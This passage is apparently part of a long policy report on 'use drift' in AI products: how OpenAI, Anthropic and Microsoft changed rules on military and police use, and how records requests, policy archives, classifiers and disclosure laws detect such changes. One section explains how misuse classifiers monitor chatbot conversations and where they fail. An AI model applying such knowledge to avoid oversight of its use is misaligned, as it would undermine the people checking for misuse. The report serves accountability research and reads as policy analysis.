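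A ban may also only move the work to other models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said some users had switched to open-source models, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). The Malian government ended up running its system locally on other models.

One of the Chinese cases involved software that ranked air-defence sites and other targets, including some in Taiwan, by value and vulnerability. The American military reportedly used Claude for a similar purpose in Iran. Anthropic treated the Chinese work as misuse but did not publicly object to the American use, presumably because the Pentagon's contract allowed it. Readers therefore cannot reliably tell from the published ban on targeting software whether any army uses Claude for targeting.

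### The two sets of rules compared

The table compares OpenAI's principles with Anthropic's policy because those two texts cover government work in the most detail, though their scopes differ. OpenAI also has a general usage policy, which allows case-by-case exceptions. OpenAI gave 30 days' notice of that policy's November revision.

| | OpenAI's principles | Anthropic's usage policy |
|---|---|---|
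| Who they cover | Security and police partnerships | Everyone who uses Claude |
| Weapons | Targeting possible after closer review; no use of force without appropriate human judgment | No weapon design, targeting software or arming of drones |
| Surveillance | No unauthorised or unconstrained domestic monitoring | No tracking without consent, live or from stored data, and no tools for it |
| Policing | Investigations possible; no automated decisions on arrest or surveillance | No suggestions about whom to investigate, arrest or charge |
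| Exceptions | None stated | By contract, for chosen government customers |
| Notice given | None; they cover existing partnerships from publication | 35 days |

Anthropic's rules for ordinary customers are much stricter than OpenAI's. The comparison is less clear for governments, because Anthropic may waive its bans for them, while OpenAI says it will not support uses that conflict with its principles "regardless of the partner". That gives OpenAI a published minimum standard for government work, though it is loose and OpenAI interprets it itself. Anthropic showed in February that it has a firmer minimum, but that minimum is not in its usage policy.

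### Bought location data in the hands of the police

Suppose an American police force is investigating three burglaries. It buys six months of residents' phone location records from a data broker, then asks an AI model which phones were near all three houses and which owners are worth questioning.

Such purchases are realistic, since The Spokesman-Review reported that American agencies, including the Defense Department, have bought browsing and location data from brokers. Assume the law in this state lets the police do the same without a warrant.

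Anthropic's policy forbids the request on two grounds. The search tracks people through stored location data without their consent, and the list of owners suggests whom to investigate. Anthropic permits tracking that people have agreed to, but not for a prohibited purpose, and those purposes include monitoring in police investigations. The broker therefore could not justify the search by arguing that residents agreed to share their location when they installed a weather app. The policy also bans surveillance tools, so the force could not avoid the problem by asking Claude to write a search program instead.

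An anonymous count of phones on each street would be easier to defend, since the policy permits aggregated analysis. The force could probably use the count to recommend better street lighting, but using it to predict burglaries and send patrols might fall under the ban on predictive policing. The force could also ask Anthropic for a special contract, because the clause on government customers does not exclude police.

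Whether OpenAI's principles allow the search depends on how the force conducts it. If a senior officer approves it and limits it to three houses on three nights, the search is arguably neither unauthorised nor unconstrained. A detective would then have to make a real decision about whom to question. Searching everyone's movements for suspicious patterns would be much harder to justify. If the model inferred residents' religion from visits to a mosque and the police used this against them, the principles would clearly prohibit it.

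The principles do not mention purchased data. The March amendment to OpenAI's Pentagon contract does, but it does not cover a city police force. Unless OpenAI wrote similar wording into the force's contract, the Pentagon would face a more explicit limit on purchased location data than the local police would.

The result could differ again if the force bought an OpenAI model through Microsoft. Microsoft's 2024 ban on continuous surveillance without consent might not cover a single search of old records, and its ban on face recognition by American police would not apply. Google's February 2025 principles name no forbidden uses, so they would not settle the question either. If the force ran an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI company would see the request.

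## How changes in use have been detected

Outsiders have relied mostly on records requests and leaks to find out how people use AI products, since a usage policy can't show, for example, whether a police force really searched purchased location data for burglars. The companies can monitor some of their customers directly. All these methods have missed important changes or found them late.

### Comparing saved policies

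Reporters caught OpenAI's deletion of its military ban and Google's removal of its weapons exclusion by comparing each new page with the old one. Open Terms Archive, for which Bai described OpenAI's rewrite, automates most of this work. A contributor specifies where a document is and which part of the page holds the terms, and the software saves a copy of the page, called a snapshot. According to Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts*, it then extracts the text by removing advertisements and navigation links, and filters out details that change constantly, such as tracking codes in links. If the remaining text differs from the last version, the software records a new one. It also keeps the snapshots, so contributors can correct the version history if they later find a mistake in the extraction.

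Open Terms Archive checks companies' published terms for changes several times a day, so it can usually date a change more precisely than a company's changelog does. Its generative AI collection covers 141 documents from 48 services, according to its website.

Tracking changes to policies requires regular maintenance. Open Terms Archive's *Declarations maintenance* explains that a service may move a page or block the tracking software, and that a filter may stop working. A company that redesigns its policy page while rewriting the policy could therefore cause a gap in the history just when the policy changes.

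Someone also has to notice which changes matter. Bai's account of OpenAI's rewrite, for example, didn't mention that it removed the military ban. A program could help by searching each new version of a policy for a fixed list of words, such as "military" and "weapons", and reporting any that had disappeared. This would have caught OpenAI's deletion in 2024, but it would miss a subtler change, such as a looser definition of human control.

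Even perfect tracking of usage policies covers only published rules. For example, an archive of Anthropic's public page on exceptions would not have recorded the looser terms the Pentagon got.

### The lawsuit for the Pentagon's contracts

Journalists used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from American federal agencies, to see some of the private terms. The Intercept sued the Pentagon with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

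The papers cover the work the companies had agreed to do in 2025 and include OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 for classified networks. The Intercept reported that the amendment allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands (the headquarters that direct military operations). OpenAI had announced that its engineers would help the government, but not that they might work so close to operations.

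The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked it out completely, so outsiders can't tell who oversees what. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, though the two companies' contracts for classified networks, which The Intercept is still waiting for, might have one.

The most disputed document is a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003. It lists work on "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The consumer version of ChatGPT declines some military requests, including one to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. The document doesn't specify which refusals the Pentagon wanted to reduce.

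OpenAI told The Intercept that it had "never agreed" to such wording. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The government took some time to reach this answer. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the disputed document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date. A Pentagon official said the cause may have been "stray voltage or wires crossing"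 and offered to explain how the mistake happened, but then stopped replying.

A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version numbered P00003. This weakens OpenAI's denial but doesn't disprove it, because a draft and a final text could carry the same number. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's, since a contract that has been replaced is no longer "active". The replacement of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all of that section's text. The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses, but they don't establish that OpenAI agreed to supply one. The government could settle the question by releasing the signed version.

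Records suits have two weaknesses. First, the agency that holds the records decides what to release at first, and a requester may need years in court to get more. In another case, the Defense Department concedes that 5,000 documents match a journalist's request about AI but has withheld them, according to Mealey's *Journalist Says Government Can't Defend Withholding FOIA AI Documents*. Second, a contract shows what the parties agreed to, but not how often soldiers used a model or what they asked it.

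Logs of actual use are especially informative. Flock's search logs, for example, contained evidence of immigration searches. No outsider has obtained a comparable log for a military chatbot.

Members of Congress can question companies directly. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) wrote to companies that had reportedly accepted "any lawful use" terms. It asked which models the military had, on which networks, and whether the models had been trained or tested for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. The office suggested sending classified details by courier, so even a complete answer might never become public.

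### Inventories and procurement records

Most US federal agencies publish yearly lists of their AI uses, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The lists also don't cover city and county police, including those that used Rekognition and Flock.

Within those limits, an inventory can reveal a customer the maker has not mentioned, as the Justice Department's list did with the FBI's Rekognition project. That entry did not make clear what the FBI was using the product for, so an inventory is most useful as a reason to ask further questions.

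Procurement records cover the military better, since the Pentagon publishes many of its unclassified contract awards, but they can leave out the company that made the model. According to Fortune (2026), Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, whose software platforms and cloud services hosted it. A researcher searching the contract records for Anthropic's name could easily have missed Claude's use there.

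### Israeli surveillance data on Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft investigated the Israeli military's use of its products twice in 2025 and reached different conclusions. The company supplies Israel's defence ministry with software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation. In May, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) reported that it had interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents and hired an outside firm. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the company's terms of service.

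Microsoft acknowledged large gaps in the review. It could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. The finding of "no evidence" therefore applied only to what Microsoft could examine.

On 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinian phone calls. According to The National's summary of the report in *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026), the unit collected and analysed millions of calls a day. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians, so this was misuse if the report was right. Nine days after the report, Microsoft opened a formal review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run it.

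The new review did not look at the recordings either. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in September that the company does not open customers' content in this kind of investigation. Microsoft instead searched its own business records, including financial statements, emails and internal messages, and found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report, such as the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

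Microsoft probably had much of this information in May. It knew that the ministry was renting storage, and reporters later gave an account of what was in it. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information the company "could not access" because of its privacy commitments. A sudden rise in an intelligence agency's storage might be a useful warning sign in future, but Microsoft could not tell from the bill whether the agency was storing intercepted calls or routine records such as payroll.

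Microsoft cut off specified subscriptions belonging to one unit of the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services, but kept its other Israeli work, such as cybersecurity. The decision may have made little difference to the surveillance, because it came seven weeks after the Guardian's August article. Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of that article, according to Guardian extracts in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud next. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions.

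The inquiry ended in June 2026 with Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which described changes to the company's oversight. Microsoft will examine national security contracts more closely before signing them. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reported that Microsoft will also periodically check whether customers follow its acceptable use policy, especially in conflict zones, and give employees more ways to raise concerns, including anonymously.

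The checks before signing look the most promising, because a customer that wants a contract has a reason to answer questions. Periodic checks will have the same problem as the May review if Microsoft still relies on its own business records. Anonymous reports may help, but some people who knew about the phone calls did not work for Microsoft.

Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* suggests a less charitable explanation, that cloud companies may have hoped to avoid scrutiny by not really knowing what their customers did. There is no direct evidence that Microsoft had this motive. But a promise not to look at customers' data does protect the company from awkward discoveries, though hospitals and banks have good reasons to want the same promise.

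### Classifiers, usage statistics and threat reports

A chatbot's maker can often see much more of how people use its product than a cloud storage company can, because requests pass through the maker's own model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. A misuse classifier of this kind scores each request or answer, and the company chooses which scores trigger a block or a closer look.

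Companies publish threat reports that describe some of the misuse they find. Each case in Anthropic's September 2026 report is strong evidence, because Anthropic could read what the user had asked. The number of cases is much weaker evidence of how common misuse is, because a company chooses which cases to publish and a better classifier would find more of them even if misuse stayed the same. A group that hid its work better than the Yemeni rocket builders did might not appear in the report.

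Threat reports also concentrate on misuse. If police forces adopted a new use that the policy allowed, their use would have drifted, but the company would have nothing to report.

Usage statistics could fill that gap, and a company can produce them without having staff read private conversations. In Anthropic's Clio system, for instance, a model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and analysts study the groups. The system leaves out very small groups because a description of one might identify somebody. That rule is sensible, but it could hide a new police or military use, which would probably start as a very small group.

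### How many conversations it takes to see a change

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to know whether police use of its chatbot has risen from 0.1% of conversations to 0.3%. An analyst draws a random sample of conversations from each of two periods and compares the share that involve police use. The analyst accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

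If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the standard formula for the number of conversations needed from each period is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen error risks. The term in square brackets measures how much the two counts vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference the analyst wants to detect. If the analyst labels every conversation correctly, the formula gives about 7,800 conversations per period.

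Suppose a classifier does the labelling. It catches 90% of police conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The table shows what it would find on average.

| In 10,000 conversations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Police conversations | 10 | 30 |
| Police conversations flagged | 9 | 27 |
| Other conversations flagged by mistake | 100 | 100 |
| All flagged conversations | 109 | 127 |

Police use has tripled, but the number of flagged conversations has risen by only about a sixth, almost entirely because of mistaken flags. Police conversations are so rare that the 1% of other conversations flagged by mistake greatly outnumber them.

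Two samples of 10,000 conversations from the same period would typically differ by about 15 flagged conversations by chance, so a rise of 18 is weak evidence of a real change. A larger sample helps because the real difference grows in proportion to the sample size, while the typical chance difference grows only with its square root. For flagged shares of 1.09% and 1.27%, the formula gives a required sample of about 58,000 conversations per period, more than seven times the earlier figure.

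The analyst could save most of that effort by having people read the flagged conversations and discard those flagged by mistake. If the readers made no errors, about 8,700 conversations per period would be enough, and the readers would have to read only about 200 in total. But they would be reading private conversations, most of which have nothing to do with the police.

A company with a popular chatbot could easily sample 58,000 conversations, so a change in the classifier's error rate is a more serious problem than sample size. If the rate of mistaken flags rose from 1% to 1.2%, perhaps because users had started to discuss a new crime drama, the flagged share would rise as much as in the example even if police use had not increased. A bigger sample would make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer without correcting it, so the company would need to check the classifier against hand-labelled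 conversations from both periods.

The formula also assumes that conversations are independent. One busy police department could produce hundreds of conversations, so counting accounts would often be safer. A detective's question about search warrants may also look exactly like a law student's.

### Where monitoring stops

All of this requires access to the conversations, which the maker often lacks where the stakes are highest.

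Classified networks are the clearest case of a developer struggling to see how its model is used. In February 2026, a source quoted in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) doubted Anthropic's claim that it could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use of its model. Two months later, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no visibility into Claude after deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). This argument served Anthropic's legal interest, because the government had accused it of keeping a back door into the software. But Judge Lin found the evidence for the argument unrebutted in the California case.

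This lack of access protects military secrets and prevents a supplier from interfering in an operation, but it leaves the Pentagon to detect its own violations. OpenAI may see much more than Anthropic did because it has classifiers and cleared engineers, though the engineers could not tell the public about classified work.

A company can also ask its partners how its product was used. But the Pentagon held such a question against Anthropic when it designated the company a supply chain risk, which may discourage other suppliers from asking.

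The problem is milder with customers whose data the company doesn't keep. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but the company can't go back later and count a use that seemed unimportant at the time. An analyst who decided in December to measure police use, for example, could not sample conversations from March. Some government customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service could have this arrangement.

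An AI maker can't see how customers use its product through a reseller, even when the reseller keeps the data. The Pentagon reportedly experimented with OpenAI's models through Azure, but this became widely known only when it was disclosed about three years later. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* attributes the disclosure to several OpenAI employees.

The maker of an open-weight model such as Llama has no conversations to monitor. If another company improves its monitoring, that may push some of its users to such models, and the company's figures would then show misuse falling.

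### Claude and the strikes on Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Amnesty International reported that it killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations investigated and concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. By June the Pentagon was investigating but had not publicly accepted responsibility, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

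The campaign relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that grew out of the project Google left in 2018. The Next Web reported that Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them by importance and help match weapons to them. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and reportedly 13,000 by 6 April. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

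This is fairly good evidence that Claude helped with targeting in general, but it doesn't establish that Claude had any part in choosing the school. The target could have come from another tool in Maven, a list drawn up before the war, or an analyst who used no AI.

In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, because "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, since a human makes the final decision, and that he thought this principle had been obeyed. The Next Web pointed out that these statements are hard to reconcile. Amodei may have been relying on what the Pentagon says about its procedures, which is reasonable, but he could not have checked whether anyone followed them that day.

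Even a record of human approval would not show whether people had made real decisions. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI, warned that faster targeting could turn human decisions into a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, had a similar worry about adding Claude to the system. An investigator would also need to know how long people spent on each target and how often they rejected one.

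The uncertainty can disappear as a story passes from one source to another. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from press reports. Its entry on the strike, *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), has a summary, labelled as AI-generated, that calls Claude "reportedly involved". The explanation below it includes a caveat that Claude's exact use is uncertain. A researcher who counted entries by title would still record a deadly Claude incident, from press coverage in which Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know.

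Better evidence would have to come from the prompts and answers. If anyone kept them, they are on systems that the Pentagon and its contractors control.

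## What companies and governments must disclose about uses

California, the European Union and the US federal government all require some disclosure about what AI is for. None of their rules requires a company to announce that customers have started using its product for something new, though some of the required disclosures would show such a change indirectly.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers of frontier models, the largest and most powerful AI systems. Before releasing a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, a developer must publish a transparency report on its website. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use" among the required contents. Some of the law's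 duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but the reporting requirement applies to all frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

Rewriting a usage policy does not create a new or modified model, so under this wording it would not require a new report. If SB 53 had been in force when OpenAI deleted its military ban, the company could have waited until its next model release to publish the new restrictions. That might be only a few months, since developers release models often. But the next report would list only the current rules, so readers would have to compare it with the previous one to notice that a ban had been removed.

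The law is stricter about the safety framework, a separate document on how a large developer handles catastrophic risks. Developers must update it every year and whenever they make a "material modification". Legislators could have required similar updates to disclosures of intended uses, but they were mainly concerned with dangerous capabilities. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), they wrote that reporting would help the government respond if such capabilities emerged. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed the year before.

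The reports would probably omit government exceptions, because terms written for one agency are not "generally applicable". A military model retrained to refuse fewer requests might count as a substantially modified version, which would require its maker to publish a report on its intended uses. The maker would surely ask to keep some of that secret. SB 53 already lets developers redact their safety frameworks to protect national security, trade secrets and cybersecurity, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes. Goodwin adds that the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a risk assessment could also leave out military use.

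### The European Union's AI Act

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date. The Act's annexes require this documentation to cover the model's intended tasks and the acceptable use policies that apply to it. A maker that dropped a ban from its acceptable use policy would therefore have to revise the documentation even if the model stayed the same. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

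Developers must give one version of this documentation to companies that build the model into their own products, a duty that Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, also describes. The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the European Commission, and national authorities can request a fuller version but must protect any trade secrets in it. The public has no right to either version. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the Act requires little public transparency from these developers beyond a summary of their training data. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to comply with the Act, encourages them to consider publishing more. Of the 13 companies in the index, seven had signed the code in full, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI had signed part of it, and Meta had not signed.

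The documentation duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but penalties only became available a year later. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it asked for the documents, a regulator with these powers could discover a rule change that the public had missed.

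The regulator might not learn about a change of use that a private contract allowed. It would see the contract only if the "applicable" policies include terms written for one customer, which is debatable. The EU AI Act also does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its documentation rules are more likely to reveal an exception made for a European police force than one made for an army.

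### Federal inventories of AI uses

American federal agencies must report their own uses of AI, and these reports are a closer guide to actual practice than a maker's policy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies, set the latest rules in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Agencies had to send OMB their lists of uses by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026. The rules exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and they let other agencies omit AI that is part of a national security system, along with most basic and applied research.

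An agency can report 20 common uses collectively, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code. It must list every other use individually, along with any common use it considers "high-impact". Each entry can include the problem the AI is meant to solve, the supplier's name, and the date the use began.

Suppose a department buys a chatbot to draft letters, and its investigators later use it to rank tips about suspects. Ranking tips is not on the list of common uses, so the department should report it as a new entry with its own start date. That date would be better evidence of when a use began than most cases from earlier years provided. But the form doesn't ask whether a use has changed, so nothing would connect the new entry to the chatbot's original use. The entry could also appear up to a year late, since OMB only encourages agencies to update their public lists between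 annual inventories.

Comparing one year's list with the next is also harder than it should be. OMB gives each use a permanent identification number but lets agencies delete the numbers from the public version, so outsiders have to match entries by name and description, which may have changed. FedScoop found that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition appeared in the Justice Department's 2023 inventory but not in its 2024 inventory. The project might have ended, or the department might have decided that it no longer had to list it. Under the 2025 guidance, an agency must list a discontinued use once more and mark it as retired, which should prevent some of this uncertainty. An agency can still remove a use that no longer meets the criteria for inclusion.

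Agencies may withhold an entry where the law allows secrecy, but OMB tells them to remove only the sensitive details and publish the rest. They may not withhold anything merely to avoid embarrassment or hide a violation of the law. The standard is sensible, but each agency decides for itself what it may withhold.

Federal inventories of AI uses have grown quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies for 2025, against 2,133 at 41 agencies for 2024. This is a rise of 69%, although ExecutiveGov calls it more than double. The average per agency rose from 52 to 64, so additional agencies reporting accounted for much of the growth. A longer inventory is therefore weak evidence that agencies have found new kinds of use.

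OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) requires agencies buying language models to collect each supplier's acceptable use policy, among other documents, according to ExecutiveGov. The purpose is to check models for political bias. An agency could also use the documents to notice that a supplier had changed its usage policy, but it has no duty to tell anyone else.

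### What companies tell investors

Publicly traded companies must disclose risks to their business, which for an AI company can include its rules on use. Amazon's 2022 proxy statement, for example, described the moratorium on police use of Rekognition more precisely than the original announcement had.

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies must submit before first selling shares to the American public. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. It also said that its positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash",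 according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (2026). On 2 October, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) had reported similar warnings about lost revenue.

These warnings describe usage restrictions as a business risk because Anthropic lost a large customer by enforcing one. An investor would have learned little about drift from them, since the dispute had been in the news for eight months.

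A company must tell investors about a new use only if the use is financially important. If Anthropic loosened its rules for one small agency, the contract might be worth too little to mention, even if the change mattered a lot to the people the agency watched. Filings do have two advantages over a policy page. Investors can sue over misleading statements, which encourages careful wording, and the Securities and Exchange Commission keeps dated copies that the company cannot quietly replace.

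### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Some companies disclose more than the law requires. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, measures how much companies disclose. For the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed 89% of the time and discussed the remaining cases. Companies could then contest their scores, which raised the average by almost ten points.

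Three groups of indicators bear on use drift.

- **Usage policy** (five indicators): who may use the model, what they may do with it, how the company enforces its policy, how often it does so, and whether the rules vary by region.
- **Usage data** (five indicators): how much people use the model, for what and where, through which channels, and how long the company keeps their data.
- **Impact** (seven indicators): which products and customers rely on the model, including its five largest government contracts.

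The table gives the number of indicators on which some of the companies scored, worked out from the published percentages.

| | Usage policy (of 5) | Usage data (of 5) | Impact (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Google | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Amazon | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of all 13 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Companies are much more willing to publish their rules than to reveal how customers use their products. All 13 companies earned the points for stating which users and uses they permit. Meta earned no other usage policy points, so it got none for explaining how it enforces its rules. Amazon and xAI scored nothing on impact, which means neither listed its largest government contracts.

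A company can score well and still leave the public uninformed. Wan and colleagues give a company the point if it explains that it lacks the information and names whoever has it. They usually also give the point if a contract forbids disclosure. The AI company Writer scored on all five usage data indicators, yet it is among the companies that reported lacking key information about how their business customers use their models. This is fair to a company that really doesn't know, but a researcher looking for drift would still have no data.

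Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. That fall exaggerates the change in company behaviour, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, made several stricter and kept only nine unchanged. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report is a clearer sign of declining cooperation. It fell from 74% to 30% in a year.

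The index has an indicator for publishing a log of changes to the model, and every company earned that point. It has no such indicator for changes to the usage policy, so OpenAI could delete another ban without losing a point, as long as it published the new text.

### A model disclosure for one policy change

A useful notice of a policy change would show the old and new rules alongside what the company already knew about how people were using its products. The table contains a draft of such a notice for OpenAI's January 2024 revision, based on facts that became public at various times.

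| Item | What the notice could have stated | When the public could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | No "military and warfare", listed under activity with a high risk of physical harm | Already public |
| New text | Those words deleted; no harming people, and no developing or using weapons | 10 January 2024 |
| Reason | OpenAI wants to pursue national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA | 16 January 2024, through the press |
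| Customers affected | Everyone on OpenAI's own terms, but not those who buy through Microsoft | April 2024, when Microsoft explained which terms applied |
| Exceptions granted | The number and kind of any permissions given under the old ban, or "none" | Still unknown |
| Known uses before the change | DARPA's competition, announced in August 2023; Microsoft's service for government customers, open since June 2023 | 2023, in announcements that did not mention the ban |
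| Date of effect | 10 January 2024 | The same day, in the changelog |

OpenAI could have filled in every row on the day of the revision. Most of the facts were harmless to publish and several were already public, but a reader had to collect them from separate places over three months. If they had all been on one page, nobody could have mistaken the revision for a tidying of the text.

Anthropic already publishes some of the information that a notice of usage policy changes would include. It keeps its June 2024 policy online, marked as replaced, with the effective date and a link to the previous version. It published a summary of changes with its 2026 policy, which specifies the customers it covers. The exceptions and the earlier uses are still missing.

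The dates in those rows would need to be exact. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had supported the American military "since June 2024". Its policy allowing government exceptions took effect on 6 June 2024, so the month alone doesn't show whether the use or the rule came first.

The row on known uses would be the hardest to fill in honestly. A company that keeps no logs could truthfully write "none known", so it should also state where it looked, for instance in its contracts, its own records and reports from resellers. For uses it cannot see, it could name the company or agency that has the information, as the index allows.

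If companies had to give notice only when the public text changed, they could leave out government exceptions and avoid disclosure by making every change in private contracts. They would therefore also have to give notice of each new kind of exception. A company might still respond by writing a vaguer policy that it never needs to revise, and no form of notice would prevent that.

### Secrecy and partial disclosure

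Governments have good reasons to keep some uses secret. An enemy that learns which model helps choose targets can study that model's mistakes and try to provoke them. Limits can be sensitive too, since an opponent who learns of a ban on autonomous weapons knows what a system will not do. But OpenAI published its limits on weapons and surveillance in February 2026 and the Pentagon kept the contract, so publishing limits in general terms is evidently tolerable in at least some cases.

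Disclosing the kind of use is also much less sensitive than disclosing the details. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the military used Claude for "intelligence analysis" and "modeling and simulation", among other things. An adversary would learn very little from that. An equally general statement could have corrected Anthropic's incomplete public page on exceptions long before the lawsuit did.

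Commercial confidentiality is a stronger reason to withhold a customer's name, price and plans than to withhold information about rules. Competitors can already read a usage policy, and they gain little from learning why it changed. But a police force may not want suspects to know which tools it has, and a supplier may fear that rivals will approach its customers. Some details of enforcement also need protection. Explaining what triggers a misuse classifier might help people evade it, although publishing the number of closed accounts would not.

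Publishing only totals by category would protect most of this information. OMB already requires such totals for waivers, which let an agency skip a safety requirement for a particular AI use. Even if the use is secret, the agency must publish how many uses have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each. The Defense Department is exempt from the inventory but must follow this rule, except for AI in national security systems, which the requirements don't cover.

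An AI company could report its exceptions in the same way, but small numbers could reveal who its customers are. Suppose it reports five exceptions for intelligence analysis and one for offensive cyber operations. Few agencies conduct offensive cyber operations, so many readers would guess the customer. The company could publish a range, such as "one to four", or merge the cyber exception into a wider category. A range would be better, because merging could hide a new kind of use when it first appears.

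Delayed publication works for facts that become less sensitive over time, such as the date an agency first used a model. A company could publish customers' names and dates of first use after a year unless the government gave a specific reason to wait longer. This would take about as long as The Intercept's lawsuit over the 2025 contracts, without requiring a news outlet to sue. But people could not object until the use was well established, so the company should publish the category of use and the rule change immediately, even if it publishes the names later.

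Some details may have to stay secret for much longer. A company or agency could disclose these in confidence to an oversight body, much as companies give documentation to regulators under the AI Act. Someone outside the contract could then check the published totals. The public would still have to trust the overseers to ask for the details and to object when a use had changed.

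## Rules that could bind a product to its purpose

Disclosure can reveal a new use of a product, but it doesn't stop people from continuing it. Other rules restrict the use itself. Some apply to the data and others to the product, the buyer or the maker, so one rule can allow a use that another prohibits.

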